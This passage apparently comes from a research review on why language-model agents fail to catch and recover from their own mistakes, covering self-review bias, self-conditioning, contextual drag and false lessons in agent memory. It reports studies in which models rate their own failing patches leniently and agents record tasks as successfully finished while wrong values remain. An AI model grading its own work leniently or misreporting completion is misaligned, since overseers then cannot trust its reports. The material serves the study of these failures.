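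AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so raising every rating by two points would not change it. It fell because the model raised its ratings mainly for patches that failed, which are the ones a review needs to catch. The paper attributes these scores to GPT-5 in one place and to Claude Sonnet 4 in another, so it is unclear which model they came from.

In a related test on patches with security flaws, models in a fresh context gave similar ratings whether researchers told them that they had written the patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author. A given model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Models were much more lenient when they rated a patch in the conversation where they had written it. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce this bias on the same task.

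The bias almost disappeared when another model had written the patch. In the correctness test, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented that patch as the reviewer's own. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of patches it didn't write could therefore see an excellent score and still deploy an agent that is lenient with its own patches.

Agents that use tools show a similar gap. In *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built ReflecTool-Bench, a set of 968 dialogues that involve 88 software tools and contain planted errors. Models had to diagnose errors in other parties' dialogues in one task, and detect and repair their own earlier tool-use mistakes in another. Performance across 12 models was much lower on the second task. Having to repair errors may explain some of the difference, but the models also identified users'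 errors more reliably than the assistant's.

### Training data, role, familiarity and commitment

Training affects whether a model corrects itself while it is still working. The fine-tuning result is one example. Tsui also found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better when the error was in their own turn. Code review is a different task, and more reasoning did not remove the bias there. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for abandoning a bad line of argument before it answers, but that gives it little practice in grading a patch it has already submitted.

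There is also direct evidence that conversational role affects whether a model corrects an error. Tsui compared the internal activity of two small models when an error was in their own turn and when the same error was in the user's message. Tsui then shifted a model's activity along the average difference while it processed an error in its own turn. On GSM8K problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The improved accuracy was still far below the 65.2% the model reached when the error was in the user's message.

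Adding "Wait" barely changed the model's activity along this direction, though it greatly improved correction. At least two mechanisms therefore seem to be involved, and a model can start correcting an error without treating it as someone else's.

A model may also overlook errors in its own work because the text is familiar to it. When language models choose between texts, they tend to favour their own, which is called self-preference. Khullar and colleagues cite Panickssery and colleagues, who link this preference to GPT-4's ability to recognise its own writing. They also cite Wataoka and colleagues, who trace it to familiarity because a model gives higher scores to text that is predictable to it, as its own text is. Self-preference is not always a mistake, since a strong model's answer may be the better one. The code experiment avoids this problem by comparing ratings of the same patch.

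In that experiment, the bias was strong only when the model had written the patch and the conversation also showed it as the model's work. Familiarity alone cannot explain the bias, because a model's own patch is just as familiar in a fresh context, where the ratings were almost perfectly ordered. Role alone cannot explain it either, because another model's patch caused little bias when the conversation presented it as the reviewer's own.

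One would expect that combination from commitment, the tendency to defend a course of action after choosing it, which psychologists have documented in people. In a language model, it could arise because text that makes a claim usually goes on to agree with it. But commitment is more a description of the pattern than an explanation, and Khullar and colleagues leave the underlying cause to future work. They report that the bias persists after a reasoning model's original reasoning is removed from the conversation, so the model can be lenient without rereading its old justification.

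If a model's commitment to a claim grew with every turn, its errors should become harder to correct. Chen and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.3-70B by waiting one more turn before adding the relabelled copy of the false claim. The memory label still raised the share of explicit corrections by 93 points, compared with 87 when they added it immediately. One extra turn is too short a delay to show whether this holds for an agent that works for days.

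### What a fresh context can and cannot repair

The simplest remedy is to review the work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. This removes the signs that the work is the model's own, along with earlier claims that could influence its judgement. A failed draft in the context can also make the next attempt more likely to repeat the same mistake. In the code-correctness test, moving to a fresh context alone restored the AUROC to 0.99.

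The benefit was smaller in a test that required finding specific mistakes. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and then review them in four ways. Song scored the reviews by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of planted errors found and the share of reported problems that matched a planted error.

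| Review | F1 | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | 22.7% |

Review in a fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single review. Even the best reviews missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

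Several problems make this weak evidence about the size of the benefit. The fresh-session reviews were in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean, which may have affected both the reviews and the automatic scoring. Song also excluded one of the three runs in which the model reviewed its work once in the same session, because the records did not show whether that run's findings were unedited model output. With that run included, the fresh session's advantage over a single same-session review would have been statistically significant.

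A reviewer in a fresh session can also lack information it needs. If a program runs perfectly but does something the user did not ask for, a reviewer that sees only the program cannot tell. Adding the original request did not improve the reviews in Song's experiment, but a reviewer could in principle spot most of the planted errors, such as contradictions or wrong facts, without it. For an agent, a reasonable compromise is to give the new session the user's request, the finished work and any test results, but not the agent's own account of why the work is correct.

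The new session still runs the same model, so any false belief stored in its parameters remains. Switching to another model may not solve this, because different models can share errors. A fresh session also missed errors in Song's own paper, which Claude Code, the coding agent that Song used to run the experiment, had helped draft. The session found 15 errors in the draft but missed the wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 references. Another session, which focused on the references, found those. Song suggests that the earlier session missed them because a model cannot verify a citation without looking it up.

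## How mistakes left in the context lead to further mistakes

A fresh session removes both the signs that the work is the model's own and the failed attempts, which can cause new errors even when nobody asks the model to judge them. Self-conditioning is the rise in a model's error rate when its context already contains its own earlier errors. Contextual drag is the tendency of a failed attempt in the context to lead to new attempts with a similar structure and similar errors. Deleting an agent's mistakes from the context does not undo any file changes or sent messages that resulted from them.

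### Why errors make errors more likely

A language model learns to predict how texts continue. If a page of arithmetic has several wrong sums near the top, it probably has others further down, because whoever wrote it was careless. A model that has learned this pattern gives wrong sums a higher probability after a page of mistakes than after a clean one, even if it can add correctly.

Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to a text being by a careful writer, who makes a mistake in 1% of lines, and 5% to it being by a careless one, who makes a mistake in 30%. The predicted error rate is then about 2.5% of lines. After one line with a mistake, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the careless writer to 61% and the predicted error rate to 19%. These numbers are invented, and a real model does not do this calculation explicitly. But models do pick up patterns from the examples in their context,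 including their own mistakes, through an ability called in-context learning.

A model can also copy the text of an earlier mistake directly. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) showed small agents a failed tool call and its error message. The agents then repeated the call word for word as their next action in 19% of cases, though they had never chosen it before seeing it.

These agents had at most 1.7 billion parameters, but much larger models also repeat themselves. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) placed a wrong answer in a model's previous turn and then repeated the question without comment. For models including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performance fell by 38% on spatial mathematics problems and by 40% on programming problems. A user who repeats a question without complaint may seem satisfied with the earlier answer, which could account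 for part of the fall.

### The running-sum experiment

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a long task in which every step is trivial. The model receives a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99, and keeps a running total that starts at zero. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to the total and replies with only the new total. If the total is 57 and the user names a word worth −64, the right reply is −7. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must be a mistake in carrying out the steps.

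In a test of seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest were almost always right on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

A simple formula gives the number of steps one would expect. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes H steps without a mistake with probability pᴴ. Setting this to one half gives

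H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

If errors are independent, their rate is constant and the model never corrects one, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps.

In the experiment, Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model had correctly updated its own previous total, even if that previous total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the conversation went on.

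The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, only length can explain a decline since the first turn. If accuracy at turn 100 falls as the share of errors rises, length cannot explain the drop, because it is the same for every share.

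After an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, but larger models lost less, and three with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still almost perfect. But when the history contained errors, accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose, even for these three models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern their context contains, which improves their accuracy when the examples are good but lowers it when they are bad.

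*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a related experiment on long answers, which varied whether the earlier parts of a model's own answer were correct. Corrupting those parts lowered later accuracy more than correcting them raised it. Accuracy also fell with greater length when the share of correct material stayed the same.

### What self-conditioning changes in a long task

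Self-conditioning cannot shorten H as the formula defines it, because H counts steps up to the first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistakes to condition on. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses the same reasoning to bound the chance of an error-free run, which depends only on the error rate after a correct history.

That rate can rise by itself, though. Guo and colleagues studied puzzles in which a model must track a row of items as they are rearranged. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. In their fitted model, the error rate grows by about 0.1 percentage points per step. If an AI started with a 1% error rate and worsened at that pace, it would have an even chance of completing about 28 steps, compared with 69 if its error rate stayed at 1%.

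A designer can also reduce further mistakes by making single steps more reliable. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model worked through MD5, a standard checksum, in a chain of 196 dependent tool calls. A model needs about 99.65% accuracy on each call to have an even chance of getting them all right. The paper's method repeats individual operations and takes the most common result.

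An agent on a long task will almost certainly make some mistakes, so its success depends on whether it can return to a low error rate afterwards. Self-conditioning makes this harder because it causes each mistake to lead to more new ones. Errors multiply if they cause new ones faster than review removes old ones.

Real agent failures often look like self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures on three benchmarks for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or built on them until the task failed. They estimate that about 20% of failures fit this description on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, 33% on the simulated shop WebShop and 48% in the simulated households of ALFWorld. Nobody reran the same tasks with the early mistakes removed, so self-conditioning has not been confirmed as the cause.

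### What removed the effect

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which reasoned at length before each reply, did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task instead of continuing the text. The surrounding program also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so each new turn was more independent of the old ones. The researchers inspected the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

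Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not have this effect on Gemma 3. Asking Gemma 3 to check and recalculate the previous total before each step helped at first, but the extra text filled its context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The same instruction barely improved the thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better. In tests on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the model stayed accurate for longer when it could see fewer old turns. This suits a running sum, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. It suits programming less well, because a programmer may need to remember why a file changed two hours ago.

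### A failed draft shapes the next one

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that had already learned to reason at length. They tested 11 models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, two sets of general and scientific questions, one programming task and the Game of 24.

The draft solutions for each task came from the three open-weight models that did best on it. The test included only problems that these models had answered correctly at least twice and incorrectly at least twice, so the problems were hard but solvable. A model either solved each problem from scratch or first received one or two wrong drafts. A model that received a draft was instructed to go through it step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a correct solution.

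The table shows accuracy on the hard problems from the 2024 AIME and from the 2025 HMMT, another mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, one wrong draft | HMMT, no draft | HMMT, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
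| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points, but GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, lost about two-thirds of its accuracy on both sets. The AIME figures come from only ten problems, each attempted 16 times. The Game of 24 results are stronger evidence because they cover 653 puzzles. On those, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 41.6%.

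Frontier models lost much less. GPT-5 lost about six points on two of the four mathematics sets, and its scores barely changed on the other two, with one rising slightly. But these models took only the mathematics tests, and Gemini 3 Pro scored so close to 100% that the problems may have been too easy to reveal much. The drafts also came from weaker models, so the tests don't show how GPT-5 handles its own wrong drafts, which it might be less likely to reject.

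The experiment measures how much wrong drafts lower accuracy, not the net effect of review. In practice some drafts are right, and right drafts generally raised accuracy a great deal.

### Evidence that the structure carries over

A model's accuracy might drop because it follows the draft or simply because a long prompt distracts it. To distinguish these causes, Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of answers in the Game of 24. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the four given numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where branches meet. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other.

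A failed attempt to make 24 from the numbers 8, 2, 3 and 1 might be (8 − 2) × (3 − 1), which equals 12. Changing the second minus sign to a plus gives a correct answer, (8 − 2) × (3 + 1), in one edit. Reaching the equally correct (8 × 3) × (2 − 1) from the same draft takes three edits.

Models that had seen a wrong draft gave answers significantly closer to it than models that started from scratch. This remained true when the line allowing models to reuse sound ideas was removed from the prompt.

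Even when a model had correctly declared a draft wrong, its answers generally stayed closer to that draft than answers written from scratch. More frequent mistakes could produce this pattern, since wrong answers may tend to resemble each other, but GPT-OSS-20B's results count against that explanation. In these cases it solved 79.0% of the puzzles, about the same as the 78.5% it solved from scratch.

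### Repeated refinement and voting

Cheng and colleagues also ran a loop in which each of GPT-OSS-20B's answers became the draft for the next, and accuracy gradually declined. Voting over independent answers from the same model became steadily more accurate as answers were added. Huang and colleagues had found that voting worked better than revision for GPT-3.5, and this result extends the finding to a reasoning model from 2025. However, GPT-OSS-20B was among the models most harmed by wrong drafts, so other models may not decline in the same way.

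### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

If models were only failing to notice the errors, a reliable warning should solve the problem. The researchers rewrote the prompt to state repeatedly that the draft was incorrect and to tell the model not to copy its final answer.

The warning helped some models. Nemotron-32B, an Nvidia model, scored 76.9% on the hard AIME problems with the warning, compared with 67.5% without it and 83.8% with no draft. The warning made no difference to GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 43.8% to 25.0% with it. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, was the only one on which most models scored higher with the draft and warning than with no draft, and there the warning also ruled out one of the options.

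Models also differed when they found the fault themselves. After correctly rejecting a draft, Nemotron-32B often did better than it had from scratch, while GPT-OSS-20B reached only 28.5% on AIME. These comparisons make the models look better because they exclude all cases where the model accepted the wrong draft.

Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to abandon a faulty draft and start again. Its AIME score with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it scored with no draft before the training. The gain on the 2025 AIME was only two points. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts, so the training had reduced its reliance on drafts in general.

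Filtering the draft before using it worked better. The model first wrote a general strategy without looking at the draft, then kept only the steps of the draft that seemed correct and useful. This way, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% on the HMMT problems, compared with 80.4% from scratch. Qwen3-32B still lost 13 points on the programming task, and the method at least doubled the amount of computation.

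### Why thinking helped in one study and not in the other

Sinha and colleagues concluded that thinking fixes self-conditioning, but Cheng and colleagues found large losses in models that think. Both tested Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, so the choice of model probably does not explain the difference.

In the running-sum task, a model can ignore its old answers and recalculate the total, because all the words the user has named are still in the context. In the reasoning that was inspected, the model did not refer back to its earlier replies. In the other study, the prompt required the model to read the draft closely. Removing the instruction to check the draft step by step raised GPT-OSS-20B's HMMT score from 20.5% to 42.3%, which suggests that close reading was part of the reason the draft hurt this model's accuracy. The same change lowered Nemotron-32B's score on graduate-level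 science questions from 49.4% to 39.4%, so this does not hold for every model.

The errors also differed in how much reasoning they contained. A program produced the wrong totals, which were bare numbers with no argument for a model to follow. Strong language models wrote the failed drafts, which were full solutions with a plausible method and a flaw. A model that rejects a draft's final answer may still keep its method.

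The location of the errors is a less likely explanation. The wrong totals were in the model's own turns, and the drafts were in the user's message. Tsui's experiments with planted errors showed that models usually correct an error more readily when it comes from the user, so location alone should have made the drafts cause less trouble than the totals.

The difference in the kind of error seems to me the most important, but no experiment has isolated it. Researchers could test it by giving models the wrong final answers to the AIME problems without the solutions and checking whether the losses disappear.

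Thinking also adds text, which can contain errors. In the rearrangement puzzles, Guo and colleagues found that an error at one reasoning step made an error at the next more likely. Models that used a program to do the tracking reached 76% to 94% accuracy, compared with 17% to 42% for reasoning alone.

### Deleting the mistake

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that some practitioners keep a failed action in the context so that the model has evidence that it failed and stops repeating it. Other systems clear old tool results to save space.

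Deleting a failed step can return the context to exactly what it was before the failure, in which case an agent that always picks its most probable action will pick the same action again. In Gumaan's trials with small agents, deleting the failed step led to the most repetition and did not raise task success. Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure must differ from the context before it by something other than the failed action itself.

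Dividing the work can also limit the spread of errors. *LEAD* (2026) splits long puzzles into parts that the model handles in separate contexts. The parts overlap, and the method looks a few steps ahead, so the model still has enough nearby information to correct a mistake.

### The record and the world

An agent's record is the text it can read about its past actions, its reasoning and the replies it received. The world is what those actions changed, such as a database or a calendar. The running sum changes nothing outside the conversation, so deleting a wrong total removes the whole mistake. But if an agent books the wrong hotel, deleting the booking from its record doesn't cancel the reservation.

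Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when an agent's history disagrees with the state of the world it acts on. They used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent queries tools and commits a value to each empty slot of a grid, such as a weekly plan. They froze 319 runs after an agent had committed a wrong value, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there.

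The wrong value stayed in the grid every time, and only the record changed. The score, which the researchers call recovery, is the share of the next three unfinished or wrong slots that held the right value at the end. (It is not the recovery rate for revised answers.)

| Record given to the model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original history | 50.1% |
| Original history with a neutral note | 50.6% |
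| Original history with a truthful note about the error | 65.8% |
| History rewritten as if the agent had set the right value | 43.7% |

The truthful note identified the mistake, gave the right value and described the grid as still wrong. The rewritten history contained the same right value but showed the slot as finished. The model did worse with the rewritten history than with the original, although it should have done better if it were only copying values from its context.

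Most of the note's benefit, 11.6 of 15.2 points, came from the slot it named. In a separate collection, adding a note with only the correct value raised the score by 11.7 points over the original history, while a note that identified the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect. A system that manages an agent's history often won't know the correct value, so the gain to 66% is more than it could usually achieve.

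The loss from the rewritten history is harder to explain. Only 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost came from the slot that the record marked as done, which the agent might have skipped for that reason. The rest came from other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for it. The note and the rewritten history also differed in source as well as truth, since the note was a message from the user and the history showed the agent's own action.

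### When a clean record helps

A second experiment also varied the state of the environment. It used AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps that an agent controls by writing code. The researchers froze 65 tasks just after the agent had changed a database. They either kept the change or undid it, and independently varied whether the agent got a receipt that reported success or failure. The table shows how often the two models went on to complete the whole task.

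| Receipt | Change absent | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Reports failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The same report of success lowered task completion by 17 points when the reported change was absent and raised it by 10 points when the change was present. This pattern was statistically clear in six of eight models.

In tasks where the original action had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. In a real system, this could mean a second payment or email. The difference in wording between the reports may account for part of the result, because the failure report also included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success report was often just a confirmation.

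The researchers created these disagreements deliberately, so the experiments do not measure how common they are. Some also arise without interference. In the AgentCE-Bench runs that the frozen states came from, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and in 393 of them the grid contained a wrong value that the agent's own record listed as successfully set.

If an agent's mistaken action can be undone, a developer can restart the agent by restoring both its environment and its context to an earlier point. If it can't, the new context should describe the current state accurately, including the effects of the mistake. It can leave out the failed reasoning, which might lead the agent to repeat the mistake.

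A correct statement of the current state can override errors that remain in the history. Serval (2026) found this in a simple counting task in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Serval added 10 to a counter in one of Qwen3-8B's earlier replies, with thinking switched off, and the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count preceded every new message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

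A single reminder was less reliable. In a harder version, with irrelevant text before each message, Serval gave the reminder only once, after the model's first counting error. Of the 15 runs that could be analysed, 5 never returned to the right count, and 4 others recovered for at least five steps and then went wrong again. The wrong numbers were still in the context, so the model could start counting from them again.

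## How false lessons persist in an agent's notes

An agent that starts a task with an empty context may still repeat old mistakes because it reads its notes. Suppose an agent tries to upload a file, clicks the wrong button and gets no response. In its review, it concludes that the upload page is broken and stores that as a lesson. The next day it reads the note and pastes the file's text into a message instead. This works, so that day's record shows a finished task and no attempt to upload. When the agent reviews this record, it adds a second note that pasting is the reliable way to share a file.

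One failure has now led to a false diagnosis, a stored lesson, a change in behaviour, a new record and a second lesson. The second lesson depends on the first but doesn't mention it. If someone deletes the first lesson, the agent will probably still avoid the upload page.

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) uses the term "memory confabulation" for a false self-diagnosis that an agent stores in its reflective memory and acts on again despite contrary evidence. The word "confabulation" comes from psychology, where it describes people mistaking something they made up for something they observed. A false memory comes back into the context at every later attempt, whereas an ordinary false statement may affect only one answer.

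### Why the agent finds no evidence against the rule

The upload page works, and one more attempt would probably show that, but the note gives the agent a reason not to try. Du describes the same problem with an agent that wrongly concludes a certain request to an online service always fails. It stops making the request, so it never sees one succeed.

If an agent wrongly concludes that a tool is unreliable, it may stop using the tool and never see evidence that the conclusion was wrong. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because an agent that wrongly trusts a tool keeps using it, and the failures appear in its record. Over time, the agent's notes can fill up with unfairly negative judgments about things it no longer tries.

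A little bad luck is enough to cause this. Suppose a tool works 80% of the time and the agent abandons it for good after the first failure. On average, the agent abandons the tool on the fifth use, and there is an 89% chance that it does so within ten uses.

Du suggests that agents should have to cite specific evidence for each lesson, such as three separate failures. The agent in this example would have three failures to cite after 15 uses on average, and it could leave out the 12 successes. If the three failures had to be consecutive, the average wait would rise to 155 uses, but an agent that works for weeks could still reach that number. Du acknowledges that the cited evidence may be unrepresentative, but it gives a human reviewer something to check.

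Lessons could also expire. If the agent retried the abandoned tool once every 20 tasks, it would see a success after 25 tasks on average. But the agent would sometimes waste an attempt on a tool that really is broken.

Du argues that a false lesson does more harm the longer the agent runs. That is plausible, but Du offers no measurements of how often agents write such lessons or how much the lessons hurt their performance.

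### A mug mistaken for a tomato

Dixit and colleagues searched for false lessons in published logs of a Reflexion agent that ran on GPT-3.5. The agent had up to 15 trials at each of 134 household tasks from ALFWorld and failed at least once on 50 of them.

To find notes that had stopped changing, the researchers calculated

repetition rate = (later notes that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all notes after the first),

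where a near copy is at least 85% similar by a standard text comparison. In 16 of the 50 tasks the rate was 0.5 or higher, and they call the memory in these cases "frozen". The agent wrote 121 notes on the 16 tasks, and none of them named the object that the task was about. In the most extreme case, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. All 14 of its notes concerned a tomato and a microwave, although every trial began with the correct instructions.

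Repeated notes may be a symptom of a hard task rather than the reason the agent fails it. To test this, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and wiped the notes before each trial. The agent solved two tasks on the first trial, whereas with notes it had needed seven and eight. It failed the other 14 in all ten trials. False notes therefore clearly caused the repeated failures in only two of the 16 tasks.

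The notes may have helped overall. The paper counts all 16 tasks as unsolved with notes, but it also lists the number of trials the agent needed to solve each one, from 2 to 14. These numbers add up to 121, the same as the number of notes, which suggests that the agent wrote one note per failure and then succeeded. If so, it solved 12 of the 16 tasks within ten trials with notes and only two without them. The logs and the reruns may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, so this comparison is also imperfect.

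The absence of the right object from all 121 notes is also surprising. Dixit and colleagues identified the right object from the names of the game files. A mismatch between these files and the old logs would also produce this result, and the team doesn't report checking for one.

They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a somewhat newer but also long-outdated model. All 142 of its notes named the right object, but it solved only two of the 16 tasks, the same number as GPT-3.5 had solved without notes. In one task it made a new kind of mistake. For nine trials in a row, it copied the style of its notes and issued planning text as commands, which the household simulator didn't understand. Correcting the false belief about the object was not enough to make these agents competent at the tasks.

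The researchers also tried giving the agent better material for its notes. A program picked out the actions that had no effect or that the agent had repeated, and added them, along with the task description, to the request for a note. With GPT-3.5, 86% of the notes then named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than without notes.

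### Frozen notes and the type of feedback

Dixit and colleagues suspect that agents invent explanations when they learn only that they failed. They compared four sets of Reflexion logs. In three sets, the agents were told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and in the fourth they received the results of program tests.

| Task set | Feedback after a failure | "Frozen" cases | Meaning of "frozen" |
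|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Verdict only | 16 of 50 (32%) | Repeated notes |
| WebShop (simulated shopping) | Verdict only | 55 of 67 (82%) | Repeated notes |
| HotpotQA (questions) | Verdict only | 46 of 100 (46%) | No right answer in seven trials |
| HumanEval (programming) | Test results | 4 of 23 (17%) | Repeated notes |

The figures only weakly support the idea that detailed feedback prevents frozen notes. The HotpotQA figure counts questions that the agent never answered correctly, whatever its notes contained. The paper also compares the share of HotpotQA retries that corrected an answer, 5.9%, with repetition rates of 64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop. This comparison means little, because a high repetition rate is bad while a high correction rate is good.

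The remaining three sets differ widely in their tasks, which include writing short functions and shopping, as well as in their feedback. A repeated note may also be unhelpful without being false. On WebShop, 56% of the notes in frozen cases described what had gone wrong, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which of the customer's requirements the agent had missed.

### Lessons drawn from chance

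An agent can also draw a bad lesson from an event it remembers correctly. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a chance failure leads models to give up the better of two tools. Each of 256 invented tasks had two interchangeable tools and a log of their last 180 to 365 runs. One tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the other in 50% to 70%.

In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed with a temporary error. A model read the record of this run and wrote a lesson, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A new session of the same model then received the lesson, the log and the result of the last run, and named the tool it would use first in the next run.

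One failure should hardly affect this choice. In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs, or 84.2%. One more failure would lower that to 83.8%, still far above the other tool's 60.4%.

Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson from the failure. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, it chose that tool 0.4% of the time, even though the model still saw the log and the report of the failure. The lesson contained no new observations, so it should not have changed the choice.

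Among these recent models, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One of Qwen's lessons advised switching to the other backup tool as soon as the first one fails. That is sensible in the middle of a run, but the model in the new session took it as a reason to start the next run with the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one of its lessons that a single failure was normal for a tool that fails about one time in eight.

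Choosing the other tool after a failure can be rational, because the failure could be the first sign of an outage. Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent, which ruled this out. The lesson raised the share of worse choices by about 4 percentage points with these logs and 18 points with the others. So much of the average effect comes from cases where a cautious agent might reasonably have switched.

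The lesson had almost no effect when the worse tool succeeded by luck. The models chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The lessons therefore misled models mainly by causing them to abandon a good tool, a mistake that an agent is unlikely to discover.

The instructions for writing lessons may be part of the cause. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to think about why the attempt failed and how to prevent it next time, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, which lowered the share of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for both successes and failures, which let the model write that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither version worked for every model. Because all the failures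 in the experiment were meaningless, we don't know whether these instructions would make an agent slower to notice that a tool has really broken.

### Errors that survive rewriting

Some agents keep one running summary and rewrite it after every step, instead of collecting separate lessons. Frequent rewriting might seem to give the agent many chances to remove an error. But each new summary starts from the old one:

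pₜ = f(g, pₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where pₜ is the new summary, g is the current goal, pₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, aₜ₋₁ is the last action and oₜ is the latest observation. A false claim in pₜ₋₁ is part of the input, and the model may simply copy it.

*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) follows two false claims through one run of a 3-billion-parameter agent. The agent was in a kitchen with an empty metal pot, but its summary placed it in the bathroom and described the pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation contradicted both claims. The agent corrected only its location, and that error later came back. The claim about the pot survived several more rewrites, although the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. The claim eventually became vague and then disappeared, but the agent never recorded that the pot was empty.

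Choi and colleagues picked this run after seeing the results, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how often. Most of their work compares ways of training the agent. One method penalised the model when small changes to the old summary greatly changed the next one. On unfamiliar tasks from ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the average score rose from 45.2 to 48.6. They didn't count false claims before and after training, so the gain may not come from better summaries.

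### Discarding lessons after use

An agent could avoid many of these problems by not storing lessons at all. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, built an agent that stores only its trajectories and their outcomes. For each new task, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It looks up how different uses of its memory worked out on similar tasks, and picks one. It can read old trajectories directly, or use them to write a list of successful actions, a general strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid.
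2. It retrieves up to five trajectories, and writes the guidance if its choice calls for it.
3. It attempts the task with this material in its context.
4. It stores the new trajectory and the outcome, and deletes the guidance.

A false lesson therefore lasts for one task, and the agent has to work out a new one from the original records the next time. The selection method in the first step also helps keep the agent from rejecting options too early. It gives extra weight to options the agent has seldom tried on similar tasks, and after a warm-up period it picks an option at random 10% of the time.

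Wang and colleagues compared this agent with others on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, using three open-weight models: Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. Each agent practiced for ten rounds and then attempted separate test tasks with its memory fixed. The table gives the average success rate over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent keeps from practice | Average success |
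|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 40.6% |
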